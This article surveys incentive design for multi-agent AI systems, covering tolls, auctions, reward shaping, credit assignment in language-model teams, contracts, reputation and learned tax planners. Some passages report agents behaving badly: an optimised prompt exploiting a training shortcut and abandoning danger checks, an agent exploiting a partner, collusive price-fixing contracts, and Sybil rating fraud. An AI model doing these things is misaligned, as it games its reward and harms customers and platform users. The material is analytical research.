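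The paper follows the convention of leaving toll payments out of the social cost, because they only move money from one party to another. The agents may still object to the toll, because they bear 75 in costs and pay 20 to the platform. That total of 95 is more than the 91 they bore when nine of them crowded onto B. The platform can solve this by refunding a fixed 2 to every agent, whichever server it chooses. Each user of B then has a net cost of 7 and each user of A has a net cost of 8, so everyone is better off than before the toll, and the platform's budget balances. The refund must not depend on what the platform collects. If the platform shared out its actual revenue, a sixth user joining B would raise everyone's refund from 2 to 3, and that user would no longer lose anything by joining.

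A toll at the external cost can also make outcomes worse when a few agents choose among many servers or roads. Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, measure this with the price of anarchy, the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. In the server example without a toll, it is 100/75, or 1.33. The table gives the worst values across all networks of this kind.

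| Toll | Cost rises in proportion to load | Cost rises with up to the square of load |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 9.58 |
| External cost | 3.00 | 13.00 |
| Best toll based only on the server's own cost formula and load | 2.012 | 5.101 |
| Best fixed toll based only on the server's own cost formula | 2.15 | 5.33 |
| Toll based on the whole network | 2 | 5 |

The toll can do harm, as an example with two agents shows. Suppose each agent's cost for using a server equals the number of agents on it. Agent 1 can do its job on server P alone or on Q, R and S together. Agent 2 can use Q alone or P, T and U together. The total cost is lowest, at 2, when each agent uses its single server. But suppose both are using three servers, at a cost of 3 each. Without a toll, agent 1 would switch to P, since sharing it with agent 2 would cost only 2. The toll adds 1, which raises the cost of switching to 3,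 so agent 1 gains nothing by moving. Agent 2 is in the same position, so the total stays at 6, three times the optimum.

The toll guarantees that the best outcome is an equilibrium, but the agents may not reach it. These are worst cases, and Paccagnan and colleagues cite work showing that tolls equal to the external cost become optimal as more agents join a fixed network. For a small network, their better tolls look more attractive, particularly because a toll based only on one server's own costs does almost as well as one that requires knowledge of the whole network.

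### Truthful auctions

With a toll, agents decide for themselves whether a job is worth the price. A platform that allocates a limited number of places must instead ask agents how much they value one, and they may exaggerate. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, no agent can gain by lying on its own. Agents report what each possible allocation is worth to them, and the platform picks the one with the highest total reported value. Each agent then pays an amount equal to the loss its presence causes the others.

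If three agents in a second-price auction report that a single place is worth 8, 6 and 3 to them, the first wins and pays 6, the value the second agent would have gained from the place. Reporting more than 8 would not change the winner's price, and reporting less would either change nothing or lose it the place. The winner's gain of 2 is the total value when it takes part (8) minus the total when it doesn't (6), so the auction gives it a difference reward.

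The auction does not protect against agents that lie together. Suppose there are two places, and agent 1 needs both and values the pair at 10, while agents 2 and 3 want one place each and value it at 4. If everyone is truthful, agent 1 wins and pays 8. But if agents 2 and 3 each reported 12, they would win one place each and pay nothing, because removing either of them would not give anyone else a better result. The total value would drop from 10 to 8, and the platform's revenue from 8 to zero.

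A single agent that wants two places at 4 each can do the same by registering under two names. Software can open another account with almost no effort, so to prevent this the platform would have to verify owners or charge for registration. Neither measure would stop two real owners from working together. The platform can also cheat by entering a fake bid. In the auction for one place, a fake bid of 7.9 would raise the winner's price from 6 to 7.9.

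### Choosing team size and reward together

A team reward usually becomes noisier as the team grows, so changing the team's size may work better than changing the reward. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) models a designer who chooses both. Each of n identical agents chooses an effort e at a cost of ce²/2. The designer measures the team's output as total effort plus noise with variance G(n)σ², where G grows at an increasing rate as agents join. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus b per unit of measured output. Agents are also averse to uncertain pay, to a degree r. Ray justifies this assumption for machines by noting that a very low payoff could exhaust an agent's budget and shut it down.

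If a unit of output is worth q, the best reward for a given team size is

b = q / (1 + r c G(n) σ²),

and the best team size satisfies n G′(n) − G(n) = 1/(r c σ²).

Suppose q = c = 1, G(n) = n² and rσ² = 0.01. The best team then has ten agents, with b at 0.5 and a profit of 2.5. If the noise variance quadruples and the team stays at ten, the designer has to cut b to 0.2, and profit falls to 1. If the designer cuts the team to five instead, b stays at 0.5 and profit is 1.25.

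Ray concludes that designers should respond to rising noise by changing team sizes and leaving incentives unchanged. This holds exactly only if noise grows as a fixed power of team size. Otherwise, the best reward still falls as noise rises, but by less than it would if team size were fixed. This smaller drop also occurs when the designer pays another agent to supervise the team.

Ray's agents do not free-ride in the usual way because each receives b on the whole team's output rather than on a tenth of it. In the ten-agent case, the bonuses add up to five times the value of the output. The designer recovers the money through a negative fixed payment, in effect charging each agent 2.25 to join. An agent on a real platform would need that money in advance and could lose it. The model is also purely theoretical, and real agents are not identical and may not respond to risk as it assumes.

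### Speeding up learning without changing the goal

During training, a designer may want to add rewards that help agents learn faster but leave the best behaviour unchanged. Paying for intermediate steps is risky, because an agent can complete a step, undo it and complete it again. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a kind of bonus that avoids this, known as potential-based shaping. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as the number of steps finished so far. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives a bonus of

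F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ is the value of a reward one time step from now relative to the same reward now. With γ = 0.9, finishing the first step earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Undoing it earns 0 − 1 = −1, which is worth −0.9 because it comes one time step later. Going back and forth therefore earns zero.

The same cancellation happens along any path, because the agent gains a situation's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. If the final situation has a potential of zero, the bonuses add up to minus the potential of the starting situation. An agent cannot change where it starts, so the bonuses shift the total for every strategy by the same amount and don't change which strategy is best.

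Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended the result to several agents, each of which may have its own potential. They proved that this kind of shaping neither removes nor adds equilibria, and that any other form of bonus can change the equilibria in at least some games. Shaping therefore preserves bad equilibria too. It cannot reduce the number of agents on server B from nine to five, because five is not an equilibrium when agents pay only their own costs. In a game with several equilibria, shaping may affect which one the agents learn, but the theorem doesn't show which one that will be or guarantee that they will reach any.

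The original result also assumes that the potential stays fixed during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that a designer who revises the potential has to use the new version for the situation the agent enters and the old version for the one it leaves. Training programs that store and reuse past experience can easily mix up the two versions. The guarantee doesn't cover a learned reward that replaces the original one, such as a score from a model trained on human ratings.

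### Credit in teams of language models

Developers who train language models to work as a team often give every model the same score for the finished work. *s³* (2026) also uses a shared score, but the team receives nothing unless at least one agent reaches the right answer. A successful team receives 1 minus a penalty of up to 0.25, depending on how much of its token allowance it used, so a team that used half receives 0.875. Failed teams receive no token penalty, because they could reduce it by giving up early. Extra correct answers do not raise the score. Adding up the agents' scores would favour large teams just for their size, and averaging them would encourage agents to solve the problem separately and then debate until they agree. But the agent that found the answer still receives the same reward as one that wrote nothing.

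*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a difference reward. One model, the Thinker, writes out its reasoning, and another, the Solver, uses that reasoning to answer a maths problem. The Thinker's reward is based on the pair's result minus the Solver's result alone, so the Thinker earns no credit if its reasoning doesn't change the result. The Solver's reward combines the pair's result and its solo result, because without the Solver there would be no answer to score.

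In the main comparison, all four base models scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher on the MATH500 test when trained with difference rewards than with a shared reward. On another test, AMC23, results ranged from 15 points better to 12.5 points worse. With another training algorithm, one model scored 84.4 percent on MATH500 with difference rewards, compared with 87.0 percent with the shared reward. The difference-reward method also used more computation, so these results are only modest evidence that difference rewards train better teams.

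Removing an agent can also distort the measurement. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trace Is the State* that the remaining agents then read something they would not normally see, such as an empty message. This shifts the credit for every message the agent might have written by the same amount, which makes comparisons between agents unreliable. Averaging over more runs doesn't remove this shift. Their method, C3, replaces the message with another that the same agent could have written, reruns everything that follows, and compares the results.

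With responses limited to 512 tokens, a two-agent team trained with C3 scored 82.8 percent on MATH500. The better of two established methods, which gives every message in a run the same score, reached 74.5 percent. With a longer limit, C3 improved on the untrained model by 2.3 points across four tests, compared with 1.2 points for a method that predicts the value of each decision. However, this second comparison used only one trained model per method.

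Credit is harder to measure in long chains. Chen and colleagues split the reruns of the first agent's messages in half and checked whether both halves ranked the messages in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. It fell mainly because the first agent's choice of message hardly affected the final result in the longest chain, although the noise also roughly doubled between two agents and ten. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the computation needed also grows with the length of the run and the number of messages. Reruns are accurate only if the log includes everything that affects what happens next. A developer can arrange this in a training exercise, but cannot rerun a live market after an agent's trade has moved the price.

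A team reward can also favour a shortcut that works only in training. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, an automated method rewrote the prompt of one model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise its score. Team success rose from 22.2 to 100 percent, but the share of decisions in which agents paid for a danger check fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent. In the training cases, the dangerous option was always the one that looked most valuable, and the new prompt relied on that pattern. Success fell to 12.5 percent when the experimenter removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

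The paper proposes CREDIT, a method that trains agents on pairs of cases that look the same but hide different dangers. An agent can succeed in both only by finding out which option is dangerous. Agents trained with CREDIT kept checking whether the pattern was present, absent or reversed, but the smaller open models often failed to use the warnings they received.

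## Letting agents bind, pay and sanction one another

The reward rules in the previous section require the designer to know a good deal, and the agents may know more. A platform can therefore give agents the means to make agreements and let them choose the terms. It might publish the agents' records, carry out decisions on their behalf, enforce contracts between them, let the same agents meet repeatedly, or let a group punish its members.

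### Two remedies for the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested agents both defect and get a total of 2 instead of the 4 they would get by cooperating.

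One remedy is a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 2. Another is a mediator, a third party that announces in advance how it will act for any agent that delegates its decision. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both agents delegate and defects for an agent that delegates alone. The table gives an agent's payoff in each case.

| Agent's own choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
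|---|---|---|---|
| No device: cooperate | 2 | 0 | – |
| No device: defect | 3 | 1 | – |
| Contract: cooperate | 2 | 2 | – |
| Contract: defect | 1 | 1 | – |
| Mediator: cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mediator: defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Mediator: delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Under the contract, an agent gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other agent does. Any payment above 1 would make cooperation the better choice. Both agents have reason to sign, since each expects 2 with the contract and 1 without it.

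With the mediator, it is an equilibrium for both agents to delegate, because an agent that leaves to defect alone drops from 2 to 1. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since an agent gains nothing by being the only one to delegate. The mediator must defect on behalf of a lone delegator, because if it cooperated, the other agent could defect and get 3 instead of 2.

Repeated interaction can also sustain cooperation. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance of another round after each one, which gives five rounds on average, and each agent defects forever once the other has defected. Continued cooperation then earns an expected 10, while defecting from the start earns 3 in the first round and an expected 4 over the rest, for a total of 7. No third party has to enforce this, but each agent has to recognise its partner.

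### Learning agents that pay one another

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let reinforcement learning agents sign contracts with one another. One agent proposes payments that depend on what happens and add up to zero, and any other agent can veto them. Once all have signed, they can still act as they like, but the payments are automatic. In Cleanup, one of the test games, agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Cleaning itself earns nothing, but an agent that eats apples can offer to pay others for each piece of rubbish they remove.

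They proved that if all agents can see the full state of the game and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the highest total reward. This guarantee can fail if more than one agent may propose a contract. Even when it holds, the proposing agent can keep the whole gain. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it could add a signing fee of 1 and end with 3, leaving the other agent with the 1 it would have had without a contract. A designer who wants a fairer split may therefore have to cap the payments and accept a lower total.

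In experiments with two, four and eight agents, contracts brought the agents' total reward close to the best possible in the simpler games. In the more complex ones, the proposer often settled on a poor contract before the agents had learned how to respond to better ones. Training the agents under random contracts before letting them choose mostly solved this problem. Letting agents give one another rewards without a contract worked much worse, because nothing commits an agent to pay for work that another has already done. The researchers chose by hand what each contract could pay for, which would be harder on a platform with thousands of kinds of task.

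An earlier approach had agents learn even the size of the reward. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, gave each agent a separate neural network that sets rewards for the others. After the agents play, the recipients adjust their behaviour to the rewards they received. The agents then play again, and each giver checks whether the recipients' new behaviour has raised its own score by more than it gave up in rewards.

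In one game, an agent must pull a lever, losing 1 point, before another can leave through a door and collect 10. Ordinary learners either stayed where they were or went straight for the door. Agents that could learn to reward one another came close to the best possible total of 9. In another game, Cleanup, one agent specialised in cleaning and the other rewarded it. Late in training, the rewarding agent also began to reward attempts at cleaning that missed, perhaps because its partner no longer missed and it had forgotten how to tell misses from successes.

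An agent can also use the method to exploit others. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an ordinary learner, one such agent rewarded its partner for cooperating while defecting itself. Yang and colleagues note that recipients in their experiments could not refuse a reward, and they leave open how to prevent this misuse. The rewards work by changing what the recipient learns, so the method would not apply directly to a language model with fixed parameters.

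### Four devices compared

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts on language models. They used four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma had the payoffs given above.
- The public-goods game was the three-agent pool described earlier.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the lower seller gets its price plus 2 and the other gets that same price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other.
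- In the trust game, one agent decides whether to invest more money with another, which decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. For mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a design and the agents voted on which to use. A contract took effect only if every agent signed it.

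Under repetition, agents kept the same partners, with an 80 percent chance of another round. Under reputation, each agent got new partners every round and saw their recent records. In a fuller version, it also saw the records of those partners' past partners.

In the table, a score of 0 is the average payoff if everyone defects, and 1 is the average payoff if everyone cooperates. For the prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game, the score equals the share of cooperative moves, with earlier rounds counting more under repetition and reputation.

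| Device | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
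| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a device, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o was the exception, cooperating about half the time, though less often in the public-goods game. In Affonso's tests, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. The instruction to maximise points may explain part of the difference.

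Contracts did best on average, largely because of the public-goods game. In that game, one good proposal was enough for the whole group, and 94 percent of proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as withholding, whatever the others did. Mediators came second because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest.

Cooperation fell from 0.59 to 0.32 when partners changed, and showing agents more history lowered it further. Agents were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. With the simpler record, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also fell as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 percent, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. A platform that adds public ratings therefore can't assume that language models will use them as the theory predicts.

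The last column shows a calculation in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps, which the researchers could not do for reputation. Selection spread free-riding in the pool game described earlier, but here it spread cooperation because the devices made cooperation earn more. However, these populations contained only the six models, with no agent built to exploit the others.

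High totals can also hide an unequal split. In the public-goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 it would have earned if no one had contributed, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's average varied greatly between repetitions, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe the model as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. In the trust game, the total depends only on whether the first agent invests, so a score of 1 is possible even if the second agent keeps everything.

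### Rules that agents write themselves

The agents in *CoopEval* filled in a few numbers, whereas *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) let agents write their own laws as short computer programs. Five agents share a fishery based on GovSim, and each needs seven fish a round to survive. After each harvest they discuss and propose laws, which can cap catches, impose penalties, move fish between accounts or expel a member. Software tests each proposal and shows voters a preview of its effects. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round.

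Rehm tested eight models, with 40 runs for each condition. When the lake could feed everyone, the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5 percent without laws to 75 percent with them. This difference could be due to chance after correcting for the study's six comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five members, only one of the 40 groups with laws succeeded, and none did without them.

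Giving those groups a treasury of 100 fish raised their success rate to 27.5 percent, and so did letting the agents reason at length. Groups with a treasury mostly shared out the stock and kept all five members, while groups that reasoned longer survived by expelling some. When one agent could pass laws without a vote, groups succeeded in only 15 percent of runs.

The agents often proposed expulsion but rarely approved it. Across the ordinary runs, 35.4 percent of proposed catch limits became law, compared with 1.6 percent of proposals whose preview named an agent to expel. To find out why, Rehm took one law and changed when its expulsion clause would take effect. Agents approved it 8.3 percent of the time when the preview named the agent to be expelled, and 54.7 percent when the expulsion would happen later and the preview named nobody. Showing agents the full program did not close this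 gap, although most mentioned the expulsion when explaining their votes.

A platform that lets agents set their own penalties therefore influences the result through what it puts on the ballot. An agent could also win support for a harsh rule by delaying its effect. Requiring the preview to name whoever the rule would eventually affect would help only partly, since approval of the delayed expulsion was still 32.6 percent when Rehm did this. Telling voters that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning lowered approval for expelling another agent by 28 percentage points, compared with 10 points for telling them the expelled agent would die.

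### What each device requires

| Device | Whom the platform must identify | What someone must observe | What someone must enforce | Typical abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same partner each time | The partner's past actions | Nothing | Returning under a new name |
| Reputation | Each agent, across all its partners | How past dealings went | Nothing, if others avoid bad partners | False identities, traded ratings |
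| Mediator | Agents that delegate | How many have delegated | The mediator's announced rule | A shared agent that fixes prices |
| Contract | Agents that sign | Whatever the contract pays for | Payment | Unfair signing fees, cartels |
| Sanctions | The offender | The offence | A fine or expulsion | Expelling a rival |

*CoopEval* built all of this into its games. The agents knew every payoff, the software recorded every action correctly, and no agent could avoid a payment or change its name. Each game also had at most three players and rules that fit on a page. The results are good evidence that current models can understand and use these devices, but weak evidence that the devices would work in an open network.

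*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies language-model agents that negotiate their own contracts, in forms ranging from formal code to ordinary language. It finds that the agents perform poorly in asymmetric settings, which are common on a platform where one agent has the money and another has the skill.

Contracts also depend on accurate observation. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the platform detects a defection with probability q but wrongly accuses a cooperator with probability f, and anyone it judges guilty pays the other agent t. Defecting still gains an agent 1, so the contract works only if

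t × (q − f) > 1.

With q at 0.9 and f at 0.1, a payment of just over 1.25 is enough. If q drops to 0.3, the payment has to exceed 5. That is more than a lone defector earns, so the platform would have to collect a deposit before the agents start. When work is hard to check, an operator may gain more from better inspection than from larger penalties.

Sanctions burden the agents that impose them, so agents can also free-ride by leaving punishment to others. The contract avoids this because the offender pays its victim, who therefore has a reason to claim the payment.

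### False identities and traded ratings

Punishment through repeated play or reputation works only if an agent cannot easily get a new name. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects, discards its name and finds another trusting partner gets 3 every round instead of the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. To prevent this, either taking a new name must reduce its payoff by more than 1 each time, or agents must trust newcomers less, which also hurts honest newcomers.

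*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another use of false names, in which an agent registers many identities and has them vouch for one another so that it looks like a widely used and well-reviewed business. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, and it is already a problem for the ERC-8004 registries. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that on the Ethereum blockchain, 81 percent of properly registered agents that offered a service had received suspected Sybil feedback. This was the highest share of any group there, so buyers are most likely to find inflated scores among the agents they would hire.

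Faking a rating is cheap. *AgentValve* (2026) cites a median fee of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Chain, another blockchain. Deleting the suspect reviews is only a partial solution, because it would leave between 15.8 and 86.8 percent of rated agents, depending on the blockchain, with no reviews.

One remedy is to bind each agent to a person or company that others can see, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends. Ten reviews from one owner would then count as one. Another is to base ratings on payments instead of reviews. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a seller by the chains of payments that connect it to sellers the buyer already trusts. Fake buyers that pay only their own fake sellers add nothing to this score. To influence it, they must spend money within the buyer's existing network.

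The researchers work at Circle, which has an interest in such payments. They used 66 million transactions by agents, worth $6.1 million in total, and simulated attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers. Manipulating those ratings cost 20 percent of everything the buyers had spent and was about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard recommendation method. But the average transaction was worth only about 9 cents, so an attacker might accept the cost of manipulation if a good rating could win it one large order.

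Neither remedy stops two genuine owners from trading favourable ratings. They can both pass an identity check and make small purchases from each other so that the reviews look real. A platform can give less weight to reviews that agents exchange in pairs, but this would also discount reviews from some honest businesses that buy from each other.

A reputation may also outlast the behaviour that earned it. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that existing reputation methods assume stable identities and do not directly address cases where an owner replaces an agent's code. The owner could build a good record with one model and then switch to another under the same name. Affonso's results suggest the new model could be far less cooperative.

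### Contracts that serve a cartel

A device that helps agents cooperate will also help them cooperate against their customers. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge this risk. In the four-seller market described earlier, a contractual fine of 0.15 would outweigh a seller's one-off gain of 0.14 from undercutting, so the others would not need to punish it in later rounds. Contracts might therefore sustain collusion in markets with too many sellers for it to arise tacitly. A mediator could do the same if all the sellers let it set their prices.

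An agreement that all the agents consent to can still harm customers, who would pay for it but have no veto. The platform can refuse to enforce contracts that penalise low prices, and it can refuse mediators that set prices for competing sellers. Unlike with tacit collusion, it has a written agreement to examine. However, agents could still sign the same contract on a public blockchain, where the platform cannot block it.

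## Calculating incentives for agents that learn

A designer can work out a toll or a contract by hand when there are only a few agents and the costs are simple. When agents trade with one another, keep learning and face dozens of prices at once, the designer has to search for incentives by computer. The program tries an incentive, predicts how the agents will adapt, and adjusts the incentive in the direction that improves the result.

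This is a bilevel problem, because one optimisation sits inside another. The agents look for the actions that pay them best under the current incentive, while the designer looks for the incentive that leads them to the best collective result. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives*, write it as

minimise f(θ, x*) over θ, where x* is an equilibrium of the agents' game under θ.

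Here θ is the incentive (a list of tolls, for example), x* is what the agents end up doing, and f is the designer's cost.

### The designer's gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the designer's cost changes as the incentive changes:

df/dθ = ∂f/∂θ + (dx*/dθ) × ∂f/∂x.

The term ∂f/∂θ is the direct effect, with the agents' behaviour held fixed. The rest is the effect through the agents' response, which equals how far their behaviour shifts multiplied by how much each unit of that shift changes the designer's objective f.

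The response dx*/dθ is the hard part. Let v list how much each agent would gain by doing slightly more. At an equilibrium where no agent has reached a limit on its action, v is zero. It has to stay at zero when θ changes, which gives

dx*/dθ = −(∂v/∂x)⁻¹ × ∂v/∂θ.

For the linear-quadratic network game, this formula produces the matrix (I − βG)⁻¹ that showed how a bonus spreads.

A congestion example shows the calculation at work. A very large number of small users choose between two routes. If a share x of them takes route 1, each of them bears a delay of x and pays a toll of t. Everyone else takes route 2, which costs 1. Users switch until the routes cost the same, so x + t = 1 and x = 1 − t. Leaving out toll payments as before, the social cost is

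x² + (1 − x) = (1 − t)² + t.

Without a toll, everyone takes route 1 and the social cost is 1. The toll has no direct effect on this cost. It works only through the response: raising t by one unit lowers x by one unit, and each unit of x adds 2x − 1 to the social cost. The gradient is therefore −(2x − 1), or 2t − 1. At t = 0 it equals −1, so the designer should raise the toll. With a step size of 0.25, the toll goes to 0.25, then 0.375, then 0.4375, and halves its distance from 0.5 each time. At 0.5, half of the users take each route and the social cost is 0.75. (Too large a step would spoil this. With a step size of 1, the toll would jump between 0 and 1 forever.)

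A designer who treats x as fixed calculates a gradient of zero and never introduces a toll. The same mistake is worse if the platform instead pays a subsidy s to each user of route 2 and counts the money as a cost. The best subsidy is then 0.25, but a designer who ignores how x responds to s sees only the expense and cuts the subsidy to zero.

### Training the designer alongside the agents

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) trains a tax planner by reinforcement learning at the same time as the agents it taxes, instead of calculating their response. In its simulated world, Gather-Trade-Build, agents with different building skills collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses to earn coins. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner, which can observe trades but not skills, sets a tax rate for every income bracket. The simulation shares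 the revenue equally among the agents.

Training the planner and the agents together is unstable, because each change in taxes changes what the agents should do, which changes the best taxes. An agent taxed heavily before it has learned to earn may also stop exploring. The researchers therefore gradually introduced a penalty for working, and then taxes. They also kept the planner's tax rates highly random at first, so that the agents learned to respond to many different rates before the planner began to optimise.

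They first tested the method on a problem with a known answer, in which each of 100 agents decides once how much to work. The planner found nearly the same taxes as a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In Gather-Trade-Build, it did better than the formula. With four agents, it raised a measure of welfare that favours the poor by 8 percent, and the product of equality and productivity by 12 percent. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 percent.

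The formula fell short largely because it assumes that each agent's income responds only to that agent's own taxes. In one four-agent world, only the most skilled builder earned enough to reach the second-highest bracket. When the rate there rose, the builder bought fewer materials, and the two least skilled agents lost income. The formula also requires an estimate of how strongly income responds to taxes. A standard regression gave 0.87, but the formula worked best at about 3. Zheng and colleagues used the best value in their comparison, so poor tuning of the formula alone doesn't explain why the planner did better.

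The agents also learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years so that more of it fell into low brackets. The planner, which had trained against agents that did this, still outperformed the alternatives.

### Looking through the agents' next update

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, point out a flaw in training the designer this way. Ordinary reinforcement learning evaluates an action by what happens in the same run, but a payment changes agents' behaviour only in later runs, after they have learned from it, so the designer may never learn what effect the payment had.

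Their method, MetaGrad, gives a central designer much the same tool as the agents that learned to reward one another in the previous section. It repeats five steps:

1. The agents play under the current incentive.
2. Each agent makes one learning update.
3. The updated agents play again.
4. The designer measures welfare in this second round and calculates how a slightly different incentive would have changed the agents' updates and, through them, the welfare.
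5. The designer adjusts the incentive, and the agents use the second round as data for their next update.

In a larger version of the lever game from the previous section, two of five agents must pull the lever before the other three can leave. The designer has to give each lever-puller slightly more than the 1 point it loses. The best possible total, after subtracting these rewards, is just under 26. MetaGrad came close to that total, and to the best total of 40 in a version with ten agents. A designer trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in one run out of eight, and that run used the same random seed as the search for the designer's settings.

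In Gather-Trade-Build, MetaGrad produced higher welfare than both a tax schedule modelled on the US federal one and the researchers' version of the AI Economist. That version failed to beat the US schedule even when taxes were introduced gradually, which contradicts the original AI Economist result. However, the researchers used a smaller map than the original study and runs a tenth as long, and they trained each method only four times, so their results are not enough to settle which method is better in general.

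MetaGrad needs access to every agent's parameters and learning updates, which a platform with agents from several companies won't have. Yang and colleagues suggest training imitations of the agents from their observed behaviour, but the method still would not fit a language model with frozen parameters.

Looking only one update ahead can also give the wrong answer. In the subsidy example, suppose users move halfway to their new equilibrium after each change. A designer who looks one update ahead counts the whole expense but only half of the response, and settles on a subsidy of 0.2 instead of 0.25. This raises total cost only from 0.875 to 0.88, but the loss grows if agents adapt more slowly.

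### Moving the designer and agents together

The designer could avoid this error by letting the agents settle completely after every change, but that takes a long time. Liu and colleagues avoid the wait by having the agents and the designer each take one step at a time. The designer calculates its gradient by applying the formula for the agents' eventual response to their current behaviour, as if they had already settled. The gradient is wrong at first and becomes accurate as the agents settle.

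In the toll example, suppose users again cover half of the distance to equilibrium in each round, and the designer keeps the step size of 0.25. The toll rises to 0.25, 0.44, 0.55 and 0.59, then falls back towards 0.5. If users covered only a tenth of the distance, the toll would overshoot to about 1.2 before it settled. The designer must therefore adjust the toll slowly enough for the agents to keep up. In the method's main theorem, the designer's and agents' steps both shrink over time, but the designer's shrink faster.

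The theorem guarantees that the method finds the best incentive if the agents' game has a single, strongly stable equilibrium and the designer's cost is bowl-shaped, with one lowest point. Without the bowl shape, the method can still find a local optimum, an incentive that no small change would improve. The designer also has to know how each agent's reward depends on everyone's actions.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated emission tax for 100 firms. It took 2.1 seconds, compared with 11.3 and 71.6 seconds for two methods that wait for equilibrium. In a second test, they set tolls on 20 roads in a model of the Sioux Falls road network. The method failed within a few rounds because the share of drivers on some routes fell too close to zero too early. Adding a small, shrinking amount of random choice to the drivers' behaviour prevented this.

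### Agents that switch at a threshold

The gradient is useful only if a small change in the incentive causes a small change in behaviour. An agent choosing between two tasks may ignore every payment up to some amount and then switch completely. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) gives an example with two agents. Agent 1 needs a payment of 1 to switch to the task the designer prefers, and agent 2 needs a payment of 2. The designer gains 5 if one of them switches and 6 if both do, and bears the cost of every payment it offers.

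| Payment to agent 1 | Payment to agent 2 | Who switches | Designer's gain after payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Nobody | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Agent 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | Agent 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | Both | 3 |

The best choice is to pay only agent 1. But a designer who starts at zero and tries small payments loses money on each one and goes back to zero. All four rows are stationary points, where a gradient method can stop. The table also assumes that an indifferent agent does what the designer wants, so in practice the designer should pay slightly more than the threshold.

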